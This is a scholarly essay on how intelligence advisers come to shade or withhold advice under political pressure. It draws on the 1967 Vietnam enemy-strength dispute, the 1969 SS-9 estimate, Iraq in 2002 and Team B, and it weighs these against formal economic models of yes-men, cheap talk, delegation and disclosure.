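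An adviser may also hold back on one question to save his influence for another. Pillar thinks intelligence chiefs have limited political capital for fights with policymakers, and that mistakes use it up. John McCone, the CIA director under President Kennedy, had lost credibility at the White House after the agency's wrong estimate on Soviet missiles in Cuba. When he received a pessimistic draft on Vietnam a few months later, he told the analysts to take account of the views of more optimistic officials, and they revised it. Events soon supported the original draft, and McCone apologised.

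Analysts who oppose a policy can also distort evidence. From 1965 to 1970, the CIA's economic analysts maintained that North Vietnam was not moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, despite growing signs that it was. They conceded only when Cambodian officers who had overthrown the country's ruler produced proof. Warner recounts that a CIA historian later interviewed participants and found that some had been determined not to give the military an excuse to extend the war into Cambodia. President Nixon had suspected this. This kind of distortion doesn't depend on wanting to please, and keeping the analysts further from the White House would not have fixed it.

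### Vietnam, 1967

By 1967 the size of the enemy's forces had become a measure of whether the United States was winning in Vietnam. In May the American military command in Saigon counted 292,000, while the CIA told the State Department that the total was probably around 500,000 and might be higher. Much of the gap came from part-time fighters, such as village militias, whom the command undercounted or considered unimportant. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, told a CIA analyst in July that he privately agreed with the 500,000 figure but had to keep his count within 300,000.

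Helms had to issue one estimate for all the agencies, and he wanted them to agree. In September he sent Carver to Saigon, where Carver concluded that the officers were under something close to a direct order not to exceed the ceiling. Robert Komer, who ran the programme to win over the countryside, told Carver that counting the irregulars would produce a "politically unacceptable" total of more than 400,000. The generals had been telling reporters that the enemy was weakening, so a higher figure would look like failure even if it only corrected an old mistake.

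After three days of argument Carver gave way. The two sides settled on 249,000 troops, with 85,000 political organisers counted separately and no figure for the irregulars. The finished estimate of 13 November gave a lower military total, at most 208,000, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 the year before. Later in the document, the drafters conceded that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater, but few senior readers would have got past the table at the front. On 21 November the American commander, General William Westmoreland, told the National Press Club that the enemy was certainly losing.

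On 30 January 1968, at the start of the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacking 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals and Saigon. The attackers included irregulars whom the estimate had not counted. By May, Helms was telling the White House that the CIA put enemy strength at 450,000 to 600,000, while the military still put it at 280,000 to 330,000.

The participants disagree about whether Helms ordered the retreat in Saigon. Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember doing so, but that Carver already knew he wanted an agreed figure, whatever it was. Ford's CIA history suggests two motives: Helms wanted to keep his access to policymakers, and he was already fighting the military and the White House over the CIA's view that bombing was not seriously hampering the enemy.

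Some CIA officials thought the compromise was defensible. The agency's head of analysis considered the evidence for the higher figure "spongy", and Carver argued that an enemy of half a million would have followed up its attacks at Tet. They may have had a point about the evidence, but the command had not set its ceiling by weighing it. Hawkins and his former superior later testified that the ceiling was set for political reasons. Daniel Graham, the colonel who had defended it against Carver, admitted he had never believed it. Much of this came out only because Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS. According to the historian Moïse, the trial of 1984–85 led to the release of a huge amount of information.

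### The SS-9 missile, 1969

President Nixon wanted Congress to pay for a defence against ballistic missiles, which he could trade away in arms talks with the Soviet Union. According to History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA*, he had to persuade members that the Soviets might be able to destroy America's missiles in a first strike to win their votes.

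His administration's case rested on a large Soviet missile, the SS-9. In May 1969 the Pentagon's research director said that the Soviet Union had more than 200 of them and could have 500 by 1975, each with three warheads. *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (The Press, 1969) reported that he thought fewer than 100 of over 1,000 American land-based missiles might then survive an attack. His figure held only if the warheads could be aimed separately. If all three came down around one target, 500 missiles could threaten only about 500 silos. According to the Wilson Center, analysts had judged in the 1968 estimate of Soviet forces that the SS-9 could not carry independently aimed warheads. In June 1969 the heads of the agencies were also reported to have agreed that Moscow was not then seeking a first-strike capability (Grose, *Soviet Nuclear Intentions*).

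Senator J. William Fulbright complained in a hearing that what Helms had told him in private did not sound like what Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, was telling the public. The administration pressed Helms. The Senate committee under Frank Church later established that he had deleted a paragraph from the draft of that September's estimate, in which the analysts judged that the Soviets were highly unlikely to seek a first-strike force. He did so after one of Laird's assistants pointed out that it contradicted the secretary's public position. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored the judgement as a dissenting footnote. The Senate had already let the missile defence go ahead in August, by a single vote, so by September the administration was defending its credibility as much as the programme.

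Helms said afterwards that he would not "stake the Agency's entire position on this one issue", because he was sure to lose. Past forecasting errors also weakened his position. In 1965 American estimators had expected the Soviet Union to have between 500 and 800 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the true number was 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Nixon complained about such errors, with some justice. But underestimating how many missiles the Soviets would build did not show that the analysts were wrong about what this missile could do.

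### Iraq, 2002

Before the invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Britain published its case in a dossier in September 2002. In Washington, a senator asked for a new estimate on 9 September, and analysts delivered it on 1 October. They took large parts of it from a dozen earlier papers. The agencies then published an unclassified summary that left out many of the qualifications. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

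In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee reported no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or influence analysts into changing their judgements on Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb agreed in 2005, but added that the analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt. In Britain, Lord Butler's review committee found no deliberate distortion in 2004, but thought the government's dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The committee was also surprised that nobody had re-examined the intelligence in early 2003, when UN inspectors back in Iraq were finding so little.

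Pillar, who was the national intelligence officer for the region at the time, thinks politicization usually happens without direct pressure. Analysts who knew that the administration wanted a case for war had less reason to test the less likely explanations of Saddam's behaviour, one of which turned out to be true. Asking them whether anyone had pressed them would not reveal this, since they might not have noticed it themselves, and admitting it would feel like confessing to a lack of integrity. Rovner's objection concerns the CIA director, George Tenet. He writes that Tenet came under pressure to help with the public case for war and declassified material that supported the president, although Tenet knew of his analysts' doubts.

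The best evidence against a strong version of either claim is that the agencies had already assessed Iraq's weapons in December 2000, under President Clinton, and Tenet maintained that the later judgements were consistent with those given to Clinton. The Bush administration therefore did not create the belief, but it could have made the belief harder to revise and encouraged officials to state it more confidently in public than the evidence allowed. That would fit both the inquiries' findings and most of what Pillar and Rovner say.

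### Why leaders press for agreement

A leader who dislikes an intelligence estimate can ignore it, which is easier than changing it and carries less risk of scandal. Rovner argues that leaders instead press intelligence agencies to agree with them once they have publicly committed themselves to a contested policy. They then have to win over sceptics at home, and intelligence is unusually persuasive because the public assumes that the agencies know things nobody else does. If there is no such audience, the leader can ignore the advice.

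He tests this on three pairs of cases:

- Johnson first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it.
- Nixon and Gerald Ford were very different presidents, but both politicized intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces, in Ford's case with the help of a rival team of analysts.
- The American and British governments both used intelligence to make the case for war in Iraq.

Rovner finds that domestic politics explains the pattern better than personalities or the way the agencies were organised.

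The Johnson comparison is the most convincing, because the president, the war and the agency were the same in both cases. In 1964 CIA estimators disputed the domino theory, the idea that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would follow. Johnson's advisers kept recommending escalation but didn't make the estimators retract their view. By the summer of 1967 opposition to the war was growing, and a number in a secret estimate threatened the White House's campaign to rally support.

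The theory's main weakness is its choice of cases. It rests on only three pairs, all among the most notorious quarrels in the history of intelligence. A leader who sold a contested policy in public but left his analysts alone would be evidence against the theory, but his case would cause less scandal and so be less likely to be studied. Cases where the pressure stayed private are missing for the same reason, and parts of the Vietnam story might be missing too if the CBS trial hadn't happened.

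Two more recent episodes offer a rough check. When Gabbard's analysis contradicted President Trump's claim that Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon, he ignored it, saying he did not care what she had said. The assessment on Venezuelan migrants led to firings. Both policies were public and contested, so commitment alone cannot explain the difference. However, the deportations depended on a legal argument that the analysts had undercut, whereas Trump needed no one's endorsement to disbelieve a report on Iran.

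If Rovner is right, advice attracts pressure when a leader needs to use it in public. A leader can more easily ignore an adviser whose work stays private, and so has less reason to corrupt that adviser. An adviser who is free to publish has a second audience, and the leader has reason to care what that audience reads. The leader's opponents add to the pressure. Warner suggests that critics of the Iraq war may have wanted the 2002 estimate partly as ammunition, and after Tenet cleared a few extra sentences for release, Democratic senators quickly gave them to the press as evidence against the president.

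Rovner (2015), in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, therefore urged the Obama administration not to use secret intelligence to win support for its agreement with Iran. Betts also thinks that greater secrecy would calm these disputes, though he sees no prospect of it while politics is so polarised. The drawback of secrecy is that it leaves legislators and voters with the leader's version of the evidence.

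### Is a little politicization worth it?

Betts and Rovner disagree about what an analyst should do once the leader's preference is clear. Betts thinks the harmless sort of politicization, in which analysts package their work to engage a leader, is necessary for the work to make any difference. But he says policy preferences "must never determine intelligence judgments". Within that limit, he sees a real question about how tactful to be. If a blunt paper is certain to provoke anger and rejection, an analyst might get a better hearing for the same bad news by softening the wording.

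Rovner replies that there is little evidence this works. Helms gave way on the SS-9, but the White House increasingly shut his agency out of high-level discussions. Nixon dismissed him in 1972, and the board that had overseen the estimates disappeared the following year. Tenet helped with the public case on Iraq, and when the weapons did not turn up, the White House blamed the CIA. In the SMU interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner argues that pressure also harms the assessments, because it leads analysts to present patchy information with unrealistic confidence. Elsewhere he adds that mistrust between the two sides can last for years.

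Yielding did not save Helms or Tenet, but these examples don't show that bluntness would have served them better. Nixon distrusted the CIA before the SS-9 dispute began, and Helms's refusal to let the agency help cover up the Watergate burglary may have mattered more to his dismissal than anything he wrote about missiles.

The Vietnam estimate is a better test of both positions, because Helms gave way on a number and the consequences are well documented. The decision broke Betts's own rule. The number at the front of the estimate had to fit under a ceiling that others had set for political reasons, so a preference determined the judgement that most readers would remember. Helms could still have defended the decision in something like Betts's terms, because the drafters had changed what they counted and admitted in the text that the full total was larger, and the CIA had kept its place in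 policy discussions. The case shows how easily an adviser can break the rule while believing that he has only adjusted the presentation.

Helms's bargain had some merit. The CIA kept its view of the bombing, and Carver later thought that its bombing studies had been the agency's most important contribution to Johnson's decision, on 31 March 1968, to curtail it. Carver briefed Johnson's senior outside advisers that month, and then the president. He was far gloomier than usual, and one former official believed that this had a tremendous influence because his listeners knew him as an optimist. An adviser without Carver's access could not have had that effect.

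The concession on numbers probably did not bring about any of this, though. Throughout 1967 the White House kept asking the CIA for studies while disregarding its pessimism and complaining that its officers were not on the team. Carver's optimism seems to have been sincere, so his success in March is no evidence that deliberately softening a judgement works. The shock of Tet, the public's turn against the war and the defection of Johnson's own advisers also did far more than any briefing to change Johnson's mind.

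The low number supported a claim of progress that collapsed within three months, and it left the military unable to explain its own reports. If the enemy had been as weak and had suffered as many losses as the command claimed, hardly anyone should have been left. At the March briefing, Arthur Goldberg, one of the outside advisers, asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?" Helms had accepted the military's figures in November partly to avoid sending the president a divided estimate, but in May he sent both sets of figures.

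## What formal models of advice show

Economists and political scientists build models in which they specify what an adviser and a principal each know and want, and then work out what each would do. These models cannot show how often advisers bend their advice, but they can separate causes that historical cases mix together. In particular, an adviser may bend his advice because the principal rewards agreement, or because he wants a different decision from the one she would make. Historians cannot rerun 1967 with a CIA director who had less to lose, or who wanted a different war, but a modeller can change one motive while holding the other fixed.

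### Rewarding agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a boss can end up with flatterers even if she doesn't enjoy flattery. Suppose she needs to know what a project will cost. The harder an employee investigates, the more accurate his evidence will be. She cannot see how hard he works and may never learn the true cost, so she can only check his answer against her own rougher estimate. A careful employee will usually land closer to that estimate than a careless one, because both he and the boss are trying to estimate the true cost. She therefore pays him more the closer he gets to her estimate, which gives him a reason to work. But if he can find out what she thinks, he can also earn more by moving his report towards it.

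In a simplified version, the employee's evidence points to s, the boss believes v, and he gives her view a weight of w, so he reports (1 − w)s + wv. If s is 80, v is 40 and w is one half, he reports 60. A boss who knows w can work back from 60 to 80. If she thinks w is only a quarter, she will infer about 67.

Shading therefore does no harm if the boss can predict it, but it misleads her when the employee is unsure of her view and has to guess. If he guesses 50, he reports 65, and if he guesses 30, he reports 55. Her view is actually 40, and she does not know what he guessed, so she corrects his report as if he had guessed 40. She infers that his evidence was 90 in the first case and 70 in the second, although it was 80 in both. When he gives his guess a weight of one half, each point of error in it makes her inference wrong by one point. At a weight of three quarters, each point of error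 makes it wrong by three.

She could stop him shading his reports by paying him the same whatever he says, but then he would have no reason to work hard. Suppose that an employee paid for agreement collects evidence with a typical error of 5, and that his guesses about her view are typically off by 10. At a weight of one half, the two errors combine to put her off by about 11. An honest employee on flat pay who makes little effort might be off by 20, so paying for agreement is better. But if the guesses are off by 25, her error rises to about 25, and flat pay is better. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to get honest reports.

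Insulation resembles flat pay, since it stops the principal from rewarding or punishing what the adviser says. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, explained bureaucratic pay rules in a similar way. Firms in their model make pay less sensitive to performance and allocate rewards by fixed procedures because supervisors would otherwise play favourites, even though the procedures sometimes reward the wrong person. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful advice. The trade-off is therefore not logically necessary, but no president pays intelligence analysts under such a contract.

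The model also implies that a boss should hide her own estimate for as long as possible, because announcing it in advance would remove her only means of checking effort. Yet *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, points out that bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The essay suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own bosses may take disagreement below them as a sign of incompetence. Disagreement can also be dishonest. In Kim and Ryu's model in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, people whose accuracy is hidden from others may defy an instruction in order to look able.

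Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested conformity on 500 students in Lyon. The students first rated, from 1 to 100, a painting, a piece of reggae and two policy statements, one on a carbon tax and one on illegal immigrants. They then played in groups of one manager and three workers, in which the workers answered quiz questions and the manager gave one worker 10 points and the other two 5 each. In the main version, workers saw the manager's opinion on one of the four topics and could revise their own before the manager saw it.

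When pleasing the manager could help them win a prize, workers who had started with a different opinion moved towards the manager's 56.6% of the time. When the experimenters assigned prizes at random, workers still did so 31.6% of the time. Excluding those who moved away from the manager's opinion, workers closed an average of 42% of the gap in the first case and 19% in the second. Random prizes, a crude way of insulating workers from the manager, therefore roughly halved conformity. The rest presumably came from a liking for agreement or deference to someone in charge, and protection against punishment would not remove either motive.

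Most managers rewarded the best quiz scores, but many also favoured workers who agreed with them. This goes further than Prendergast's model requires, because a worker's opinion of reggae is no evidence of how hard he tried at a quiz. Workers were less likely to change their opinion when they were charged a point for doing so. When managers' pay depended on their workers' scores, they paid more attention to performance but still favoured workers who agreed with them, and workers ingratiated themselves as much as before.

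### An adviser who wants a different decision

The employee in those examples had no stake in the project. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, considered an adviser who does care about the decision but wants a slightly different one than the principal does. He expects neither punishment nor reward for his advice.

In one formal model of advice, a minister must decide what share of a budget to spend on air defence. The right share, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only her adviser knows it. If she chooses a, her loss is (a − x)², so doubling her error quadruples her loss. The adviser would like her to spend x + b, where b is his bias. His advice is cheap talk, meaning that he loses nothing by giving it and she cannot verify it.

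He cannot simply tell her the truth, because if she believed his figures he would add b to each of them. She would see this coming and subtract b, so he would add more, and precise figures would soon mean nothing. Vague statements can survive. In the most informative outcome, the adviser divides the range into N intervals and says only which one contains x, and the minister chooses the midpoint. Each interval has to be 4b wider than the one below it, or he would gain by naming the wrong one. N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. According to the version worked out by Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, the minister's average loss is then:

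1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from learning only which of N equal intervals contains the figure, instead of the exact figure, and the second is the extra loss from the intervals being unequal.

- With a bias of 0.05, the adviser can send three messages: below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The minister's average loss is 0.016.
- With a bias of 0.2, he can send only two, below 0.1 or above it, and her loss is 0.061.
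- With a bias of 0.3, he can tell her nothing she would believe. She chooses 0.5 every time and loses 0.083, as she would without an adviser.

(The original proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected, but the theorem stands.)

Advice is more precise when it goes against the adviser's own bias. If an adviser with a bias of 0.2 toward high spending recommends low spending, he narrows the answer to a tenth of the range, whereas recommending high spending leaves nine tenths of it open. George Carver's pessimism in March 1968 influenced Johnson's advisers for much the same reason.

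The model always has a second outcome, in which the minister ignores everything the adviser says. The adviser then has no reason to choose his words with care, so she is right to ignore him. This can persist even when their aims are close, his judgement is sound and she is not vain. Economists usually assume that the two sides will reach the more informative outcome, but a president who inherits a distrusted agency may not.

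A less reliable channel can sometimes improve communication. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe an earlier example by Roger Myerson, in which an adviser sends his message by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. He releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the principal knows which situation she is in. If it doesn't, she cannot tell whether he kept it at home or it got lost, and this uncertainty can make him willing to send a message he would never send if it were sure to arrive. Blume and colleagues proved that a small amount of random error improves the outcome at almost every level of bias in the budget example. The result depends on both sides understanding exactly how unreliable the channel is.

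The result changes again if some readers take advice literally. Ottaviani, writing about financial advisers and their commissions, assumed that an adviser cannot tell sophisticated clients from naive ones. The adviser can then exaggerate every figure by b/(1 − p), where b is his bias and p is the proportion of sophisticated clients. With a bias of 0.05 and half the clients naive, he adds 0.1. Sophisticated clients subtract it and learn the truth, while naive ones overspend by 0.1. An adviser who publishes might similarly inform a leader who knows how to interpret his advice but mislead much of the public.

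### Letting the adviser decide

The minister could also hand the decision to her adviser. He would use everything he knows and always spend x + b, so her loss would be b². Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better by delegating than by listening to advice, unless her aims and the adviser's conflict sharply relative to her uncertainty. In the budget example, delegation is better until the bias reaches about 0.29. The minister can do better still by letting the adviser choose but capping his spending at 1 − b, an arrangement Ottaviani calls constrained delegation.

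| Adviser's bias | Loss from listening | Loss from full delegation | Loss from delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.27, the minister cannot believe anything the adviser says, yet she would still do better to let him decide. Keeping the final say gives him a reason to be vague, and she loses more from his vagueness than she would from his bias. Dessein found that keeping even a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

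Elected leaders can't hand a decision about war to an intelligence agency, and hardly anyone thinks they should. The result is still relevant to them because it attributes part of the problem to the leader's inability to promise that she will follow advice, and protecting the adviser doesn't change that.

Laboratory subjects are less willing to delegate than the budget example suggests they should be. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) paired managers with better-informed workers in Amsterdam. The first wave, which began in 2014, had 230 participants, and the second had 236. The manager had to choose among three projects. In three of four possible situations, she and the worker wanted the same project. In the fourth, her best project earned her 120 points and him 10, his best earned him 120 and her 10, and a compromise earned them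 80 each. Their interests agreed with a probability of 75%, 60% or 40%, depending on the session. The manager could decide herself after hearing the worker's message, or let him choose from whichever projects she allowed.

In one experiment, managers kept the decision in 63% of cases when interests were most aligned, 65% in the middle and 71% when they were least aligned. Later, when managers in the second wave could delegate only without restrictions, they kept it in 85% of cases at the middle level of alignment and 94% at the lowest. These results do not refute Dessein, because the conflict arose in only one situation and the theory does not clearly favour delegation in such a game. An earlier experiment by Lai and Lim, which Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) recount in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, is a closer test. Lai and Lim designed one game so that messages would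 be useless and delegation better, but a substantial fraction of managers still refused to delegate.

The workers in Amsterdam almost always told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they admitted the conflict or declined to give any information in only 2% to 12% of cases. When interests were least aligned, theory predicted that messages would convey nothing, but they conveyed a good deal, and managers often acted on them. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suspect that a few trusting managers gave workers a reason to keep their messages informative.

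Acting on advice did not always help, though. At the lowest level of alignment, whether managers listened to the workers or delegated to them, they earned less than they would have by ignoring the workers and picking the same project every time.

### Why a difference of opinion can help

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) gives a leader a reason to choose an adviser who thinks differently from her when the adviser has to find the evidence. The budget example alone would favour the adviser most like her. In the paper's model, the adviser wants the same thing as the leader but starts with a different belief about the facts, as when two generals both want to win with few losses but disagree about the enemy's strength. The adviser chooses how hard to investigate. He can show the leader any evidence he finds or hide it, but he can't fake it.

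Suppose the leader's initial estimate of some quantity is 0 and the adviser's is μ. Both move a fraction ρ of the way towards any new evidence, so after seeing the same evidence they still differ by (1 − ρ)μ. If μ is 10 and ρ is one half, evidence of 6 moves the leader to 3 and the adviser to 8, reducing the gap between them from 10 to 5.

This disagreement makes the adviser work harder for two reasons. First, he thinks the truth is around 10, so he expects to find evidence of about 10, which would move the leader from 0 to 5. An adviser who shared her estimate would not expect to move her in either direction. Second, the adviser who disagrees knows that if he finds nothing, she will suspect that he is hiding something and shift away from his opinion, so he looks harder for evidence to show her.

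The drawback is that the decision-maker is sometimes right to suspect her adviser of withholding evidence. Evidence of −8 would move her to −4, but he would choose 1 on the same evidence. If his silence would leave her closer to 1 than −4 is, he will keep quiet.

Che and Kartik proved that the leader should choose an adviser whose opinion differs at least slightly from hers. When the difference is tiny, he hides almost nothing, and the benefit of his extra effort to persuade her outweighs the harm from what he hides. If effort were fixed, she would be better off with an adviser who agreed with her. She would also lose the benefit if she delegated the decision, because an adviser who decides himself has nobody to persuade.

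A difference of opinion can motivate an adviser to look for evidence, but a difference of aims alone does not. An adviser who shares the leader's beliefs but wants a higher number than she does has no reason to expect the evidence to support one, so his bias gives him no extra motive to look for it. The bias adds to his effort only if he also believes that the facts are on his side. A leader choosing between two dissenters should therefore ask whether each disagrees with her about the facts or about what her goal should be, though the two kinds of disagreement may sound the same in practice.

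### Loyalty, independence and competence

Leaders can dismiss most of their senior advisers, so it is puzzling that they ever appoint independent ones or give way to them. *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis, 2024) models a leader who chooses an adviser before an international crisis. The advisers differ in how willing they are to use force and how loyal they are, meaning how reluctant they are to criticise the leader in public.

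Private advice gets some of its influence from the threat that the adviser will go public. In a simple model, a leader gains G by ignoring his adviser and loses L in public support if she criticises him, which she does with probability q. He follows her advice if qL is greater than G. Suppose G is 5 and L is 8. If a loyal adviser has a one-in-ten chance of speaking out, his expected loss is 0.8, so he ignores her. If an independent adviser has a three-in-four chance, his expected loss is 6, so he follows her advice. But if voters come to see the independent adviser as a habitual critic and L drops to 4, his expected loss falls to 3 and he ignores her too. Kent's warning about becoming "just another policy voice" therefore applies to an adviser's public reputation as well.

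In Malis's full model, a leader wants to deter foreign aggression, get accurate advice and stay popular, and any appointment that helps with one of these aims hurts another. Leaders of dovish parties gain more from independent advisers than hawkish leaders do, partly because the threat of exposure makes a foreign opponent take a dove's resolve more seriously. Malis compared this with data on defence and foreign ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. Leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as hawkish ones to appoint ministers who belonged to another party or to none, and both kinds of leader did so less often as re-election approached. The pattern fits the model but may have other causes, and a minister's lack of party membership is only a rough measure of willingness to speak out.

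An adviser who can speak publicly is harder to ignore, but a leader also has more reason to pressure her to change her advice, as Rovner's argument implies, or to appoint someone loyal instead.

Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, found that a more competent adviser is not always better for a leader. Their adviser is a government agency that prefers policy to stay near the status quo. Like the adviser in Che and Kartik's model, it can hide evidence but not fake it. The leader reacts more strongly to evidence from a competent agency, so that agency has more to lose by handing it over.

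In one model, the status quo is 0 and the right policy, w, may be above or below it. The agency wants (1 − c)w, where c measures how conservative it is, and receives a reward, Ψ, for disclosing evidence. If the evidence would make the leader choose policy a, the agency discloses it only when a²(2c − 1) is at most Ψ. For example, if c is 0.75 and Ψ is 0.5, the agency discloses evidence that would move policy by up to 1 in either direction and hides evidence that would move it further.

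An agency whose evidence is as noisy as the leader's prior uncertainty discloses it about 84% of the time, while an agency with evidence four times as precise discloses it about 74% of the time. The greater expertise makes the leader slightly worse off. Her average squared error is 0.793 with the more precise agency and 0.786 with the less precise one, compared with 1 with no advice.

A policymaker could order the agency to disclose everything. That helps if the agency already has the evidence, but if it has to look for the evidence, a competent agency may prefer not to find out. Denisenko and colleagues give the example of an intelligence chief who thinks targeted killings are counterproductive and would rather not learn where the target is.

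### Freedom from punishment and difference of aims

Insulation remedies the first problem, in which an adviser fears something from his boss or hopes for something from her. It does not give him her goals, and it may leave him freer to pursue his own, such as his agency's budget or a policy he favours. The CIA economists who denied that arms were moving through Cambodia, for example, were not trying to please Nixon.

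In the agency model, whether insulation deprives the leader of advice depends on the agency's aims. The reward Ψ stands for promotion, a bonus or future influence, and full insulation would remove at least the parts that the leader controls. With no reward, an agency whose c is below one half still discloses everything, because it prefers the leader's informed choice to the status quo. An agency whose c is above one half discloses nothing of consequence.

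The budget example gives a rough idea of how much bias is worth accepting in exchange for independence. Suppose a dependent adviser shares the minister's aims but shades his reports in ways she cannot undo, which leaves her with an average loss of 0.03. An insulated adviser would serve her better as long as his bias stayed below about 0.1. Above that, she would lose more from his vagueness than from the dependent adviser's shading. None of these models explains how insulation would change an adviser's bias over time, which is what a leader would most need to know before granting it.

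Suspected bias can do similar damage. The models mostly assume that the principal knows the adviser's bias, but Nixon believed, and did not know, that the CIA was against him. If a minister wrongly puts her adviser's bias at 0.3, she will disregard him however close their aims are. Protecting him might reassure her that he isn't flattering her but make her more suspicious about whose side he is on.

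### What the models leave out

None of these models requires the principal to spend time or effort taking in advice. Malis chose a crisis as his setting partly because a busy leader's inattention could not explain an adviser's influence there. But the main complaint about distant analysts was that leaders paid them too little attention, and adding inattention to the budget example can reverse the ranking of advisers. Listening to an adviser with a bias of 0.05 lowers the minister's loss by 0.067, compared with only 0.023 for an adviser with a bias of 0.2. If she reads the less biased adviser in just 20% of cases and the more biased one every time, however, the average gain from the less biased adviser falls to 0.013, and the more biased one is more useful. She would have to read the less biased adviser about a third of the time for the two to be equally useful.

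The models also assume that the adviser knows the right question from the start, so he never wastes time on a subject the principal no longer cares about. They therefore leave out the value of guidance from the principal, which was the main thing Kent feared analysts would lose.

These models also leave out vanity. Their principals want to get the answer right and don't mind being contradicted. The Lyon managers' preference for people who shared their tastes in painting and music suggests that real principals do mind, at least a little. To a leader who wants an endorsement, like those in Rovner's cases, even a perfectly honest adviser with the same policy aims is a nuisance. Loyalty in Malis's model means only a reluctance to criticise in public, but personal loyalty may also lead an adviser to give a leader bad news in private that a stranger would withhold.

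## How leaders bypass, replace or punish advisers they cannot steer

A leader who cannot get the answer she wants from an adviser can ignore his papers, keep him out of meetings, set up a rival, replace his chiefs, or remove the protections he and his staff have. Each response is more drastic than the one before. Job protections guard an adviser against dismissal, but they don't stop a leader from ignoring him, excluding him or setting up a rival.

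### Unread papers and closed meetings

Richard Nixon began ignoring the CIA before he took office. After the 1968 election, the agency sent the President's Daily Brief to his New York headquarters in sealed envelopes, and his secretary eventually handed back a stack of them unopened. Henry Kissinger explained that Nixon would read only what one of his senior staff had been through first. In the White House, the brief reached Nixon with a memorandum from Kissinger's staff, who made their own selection of the news.

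Ignoring an adviser harms a leader only if an unread paper contained something he needed, and even then he may never find out. The adviser keeps his staff, budget and other readers, and can try again in another form. In June 1961 the CIA produced a short checklist that President Kennedy could carry in his breast pocket. Kennedy liked it, and it grew into the daily brief that Nixon's secretary returned.

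Nixon also wanted Richard Helms, the CIA director, to brief the National Security Council and then leave before the discussion. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, objected, and Helms was soon staying for the whole meeting. But much of the important work had moved to committees Kissinger chaired and secret channels he ran. He hid his July 1971 trip to Beijing from nearly all the government's China specialists, who went on assessing Chinese policy without knowing what their own government was doing.

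Exclusion harms the way advice is received, and it also makes the advice worse because the adviser no longer gets guidance. The leader gains secrecy, which a negotiation or a raid may need, but has fewer people around him who might spot a mistake. An excluded adviser needs an ally who still attends the meetings, as Helms had in Laird.

### Rival analysts

A leader who sets up a rival to an adviser can get an expert opinion to quote, which simply ignoring the adviser would not provide. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed that independent experts write a competing estimate of Soviet forces. CIA director William Colby resisted, but George H. W. Bush, who replaced him in January 1976, agreed to it. Three groups of outsiders, known together as Team B, studied the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts.

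Two of the groups dealt with air defences and missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet aims and caused most of the trouble. The group acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people who took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. One of those people was Daniel Graham, who had defended the military's low count of enemy forces in Vietnam.

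Pipes's group complained, fairly, that the agencies inferred Soviet aims mainly from weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. But the panel had been chosen for its opinion and was unlikely to test it hard. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a way to detect submarines without sound, yet suggested that they might already have deployed one. It also thought they might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as they built.

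The agencies' own 1976 estimate was harsher than its predecessors. A CIA review in 1989 found that estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. Those errors began two years before Team B, so the panel cannot fully explain them.

A rival adviser with a public reputation is no easier to steer than the one it was supposed to check. President Ford gained little from the panel. He had lost the election by the time it finished, its findings leaked, and several members went on to campaign against President Carter's arms control policy.

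The Pentagon's effort on Iraq was smaller and less open. After the September 11 attacks Douglas Feith, the department's head of policy, set up a small group to reread the intelligence on terrorist networks. In 2002 his staff used this work to prepare a briefing that described close ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda. (Many accounts credit it to the Office of Special Plans, a policy office that Feith also oversaw. The former CIA analyst Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, blames that office for passing raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels.)

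Feith's staff gave the briefing to George Tenet, the CIA director, in August. He was unimpressed and referred them to the regular analysts. In September they gave it at the White House, with an added slide criticising how the agencies assessed such evidence. Tenet later testified that he learned about the White House briefing only in 2004.

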